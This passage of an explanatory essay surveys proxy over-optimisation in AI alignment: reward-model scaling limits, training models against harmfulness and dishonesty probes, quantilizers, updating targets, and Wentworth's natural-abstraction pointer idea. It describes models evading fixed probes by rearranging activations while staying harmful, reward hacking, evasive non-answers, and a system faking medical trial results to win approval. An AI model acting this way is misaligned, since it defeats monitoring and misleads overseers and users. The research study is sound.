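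Cross and colleagues prove a general version. For any state in which no attribute can be increased without reducing another, there is a target that increases with every attribute, yet optimising it leads to that state or very close to it. A target that includes every attribute can therefore still lead to disaster if people would regard even one of these states as a disaster. In their example, a restaurant's AI is given a target that increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

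Whether a few value directions would make a dangerous target therefore depends partly on what each score measures. If the model computes quantities with diminishing returns in earlier layers, a linear readout can add them up. But if each score grows at a constant rate with the amount of care or loyalty in a situation, the sum would behave like the target that leads to spending everything on health.

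### Over-optimising a learned reward

Experiments with learned rewards show a similar rise and fall. Nobody can measure human preference exactly, so researchers usually treat a large reward model's scores as the true reward, train a smaller reward model on its judgments, and optimise a language model against the smaller one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe the best-known result, from Gao and others (2023). As the language model moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose in proportion to the square root of the distance, then levelled off or fell.

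Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among replies, *K* measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of possible replies that are relevant to a prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

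More data raises the limit very slowly. To increase it by about 40%, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from 300,000 to 90 billion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by treating a 70-billion-parameter model's judgments as the true reward and having models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters learn it. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Because one model's judgments stood in for human values, the experiment measured errors in learning a known target, but not any human values that the larger model misses.

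*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a steeper fall. When a learned verifier chose the best of many candidate answers, true reward peaked at around 512 candidates and had dropped to 0.10 at 2,048, although the verifier's score kept rising. When the verifier instead tested answers by running them, true reward kept rising and reached 0.83. Values can't be tested by running a program, so a developer who optimised a value score would need another way to detect the peak, such as asking people about the results.

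### Training on a probe's score

A probe score is easier to exploit than a score for finished text, because training can change the activations that the probe measures. Suppose harmful replies have the activation (3, 0), the probe measures only the first number, and the model's later layers use the sum of the two. If training moves the activation to (0, 3), the probe's score drops from 3 to 0, but the model still writes the same harmful reply because the sum is still 3.

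*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents this failure. The researchers trained models to lower the scores of harmfulness probes, with a second term in the objective to preserve the models' other abilities. When the probes stayed fixed, training moved the models' activations across the probes' boundary, but the models remained harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probes on the models' new activations, harmful answers became much less common and general ability hardly changed. Dishonesty probes, updated in the same way, made a different model more honest. In both cases, a new probe trained afterwards could still detect the property.

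The improved models rarely refused dangerous requests, but often reinterpreted them as innocent ones. When asked for instructions to make a weapon, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This answer was harmless, and the probe measured only harmlessness. But a person who had asked an ambiguous question in good faith would not have got an answer or known that the model was avoiding the question.

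Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* when training damages a probe. Training can lower a probe's score by changing what the model writes, or by changing how it represents the same text. If researchers use the score only to reward finished replies, training reinforces the replies that score well, and the original probe stays largely reliable. If they also let gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights, pass through the score, training acts directly on the representation. In a test on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, passing gradients through the score made the original probe much less reliable, even when training had suppressed the hacking. A refitted linear probe could detect the hacking again.

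Fel and colleagues also found that the best reward for harmlessness came from a fixed direction. Unlike in the cases where fixed probes failed, the activations came from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's replies. The new model therefore could not lower its score by rearranging its own activations and had to change what it wrote. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen model for the same reason. It also reports that a probe's accuracy doesn't predict whether it will make a good reward, because an accurate probe may give nearly the same score to everything the model currently produces, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Even with a frozen model, the new model could still learn to write harmful text that gets scored as harmless.

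Training on internal scores can therefore improve behaviour. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also used probe readings as rewards, and trained a model to make fewer false statements and correct those it had made. But each of these experiments targeted one or two narrow properties that researchers could check independently, such as whether a reply is harmful or false. None trained a model to maximise a list of values such as Schwartz's, where it is much less clear what a correct result would be.

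### Less pressure and a changing target

A developer can use value scores without optimising them hard, for example by monitoring a model with a probe. If training does not depend on the score, monitoring does not push the model to change how it represents anything. This protection weakens if the developer discards every model that the probe flags and trains new ones until one passes. That process selects for models with low scores, whether they behave well or evade the probe, much as choosing among 100 replies selects for reply C.

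Weak steering also applies little optimisation pressure, because it doesn't search for the highest-scoring reply. It can have unwanted effects on other values and general ability, but those effects don't grow as the model gets better at finding loopholes.

Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of their usual actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the three-reply example, choosing from the top half gives an average quality of 0.88, and the top 10% gives 0.80. The system always gives reply C, with a quality of 0.4, only when it chooses from the top 2%. The right fraction depends on how common the bad high-scoring actions are, which the designer may not know.

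Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about capability. They assume that almost all possible outcomes are nearly worthless, and that random behaviour is harmless because reaching an extreme outcome takes skill. Under these assumptions, they prove that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed outcome-based objective will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

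Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies within their model. One is for the AI to leave the omitted attributes as they are. Suppose the three goods start with amounts of 0.5, 1.5 and 1, their total value is the sum of the square roots of those amounts, which is 2.93, and the target omits the third good. If the AI may only move resources between the first two, it reaches 1, 1 and 1, which is worth 3. Without that restriction, it reaches 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which is worth 2.45. This remedy is difficult because the AI has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed for it.

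People could also keep updating the target. At each step, they would choose the attributes to include by finding where a small increase would currently do the most good for the resources it uses, let the AI make a small change, and choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the target. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome. People must be able to tell which attributes have become scarce, and the AI must not prevent them from changing its target.

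This is a more promising way to use a few value scores than treating them as a fixed target. A short list that is wrong in the long run may still guide the next small step well, as long as people consider more than the list when deciding on the step after that.

### A small pointer to a rich concept

A few numbers might also be enough of a target if they pick out a detailed concept of human values that the model has already learned, as a short call number picks out a whole book in a library. A direction in Qwen2.5-7B takes up about 7 kilobytes at ordinary precision, while the model needed to interpret it takes up about 15 gigabytes. Value could then be as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, even though the developer has to specify very little.

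John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea in 2020 in *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but the trees would be hard to find in it. Neural networks that learn to predict images often have a single neuron or direction for trees. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters at a distance from the tree. A network with limited capacity needs such summaries to make predictions.

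If people's values are a natural abstraction too, a network that predicts human behaviour may contain a simple representation of them. Wentworth originally put the probability that values are a natural abstraction at about 70%, but he now makes the claim only about the things people value and is agnostic about values themselves. A developer could then train the network on rough data about what people want, and it might use its existing concept of human values because that is the easiest way to fit the data. Wentworth gave this step only a 10% to 20% chance of working, and the whole approach about 10%.

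Beren Millidge's *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* gives a reason to think that the pointer could be a direction. It collects evidence that networks represent most features linearly, such as the success of linear probes and of merging models by averaging their weights. Millidge guesses that representations are "90% linear", though he calls this figure uncalibrated. If he is right, finding the right directions would give people a great deal of control.

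Millidge also warns that selecting models with interpretability tools may push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that the tools miss. Fel and colleagues have since observed a form of this when removing an unwanted concept from a vision model's linear representation. Information about the concept could remain, but only a nonlinear probe recovered it. For example, if activations for texts with a property are split evenly between scores of −2 and 2 along a direction, and activations for texts without it score 0, both groups have the same average. A linear probe cannot separate them, but squaring the scores does.

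The pointer reply works only if the model already contains the right concept. That concept must include the exchange rates, limits and attachments that a short list omits, and it must either settle whose values count when people disagree or leave that for people to settle. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says that if natural abstraction failed badly, a very advanced AI might think in concepts so unlike ours that no human concept could be faithfully translated into them. There would then be nothing for a pointer to pick out.

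The concept also has to stay accurate under optimisation. A model learns it from situations people have described in text, but an optimiser searches for the highest-scoring situation, which may be far from any of those. The link between the direction and the concept also has to hold through further training. A frozen reader would help with that, but it would preserve any mistakes in the concept and miss any later changes in people's values.

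Even if the model holds an accurate and stable concept of human values, the developer still has to point to that concept rather than a similar one. Wentworth mainly worries that a system trained on human feedback will learn what produces good feedback instead of what people value. To avoid this, the feedback has to be good enough to lead the system to human values, but too noisy for the system to do better by modelling how people give it. Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of feedback quality that meets both conditions.

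What people value and what they approve of match in most ordinary cases. They differ when, for instance, a system fakes the results of a medical trial so well that everyone involved is delighted. A direction for value should score this case low, while a direction for approval would score it high. Labelled examples can distinguish the two directions only if they include cases like this one, labelled by someone who knows that the results are fake.
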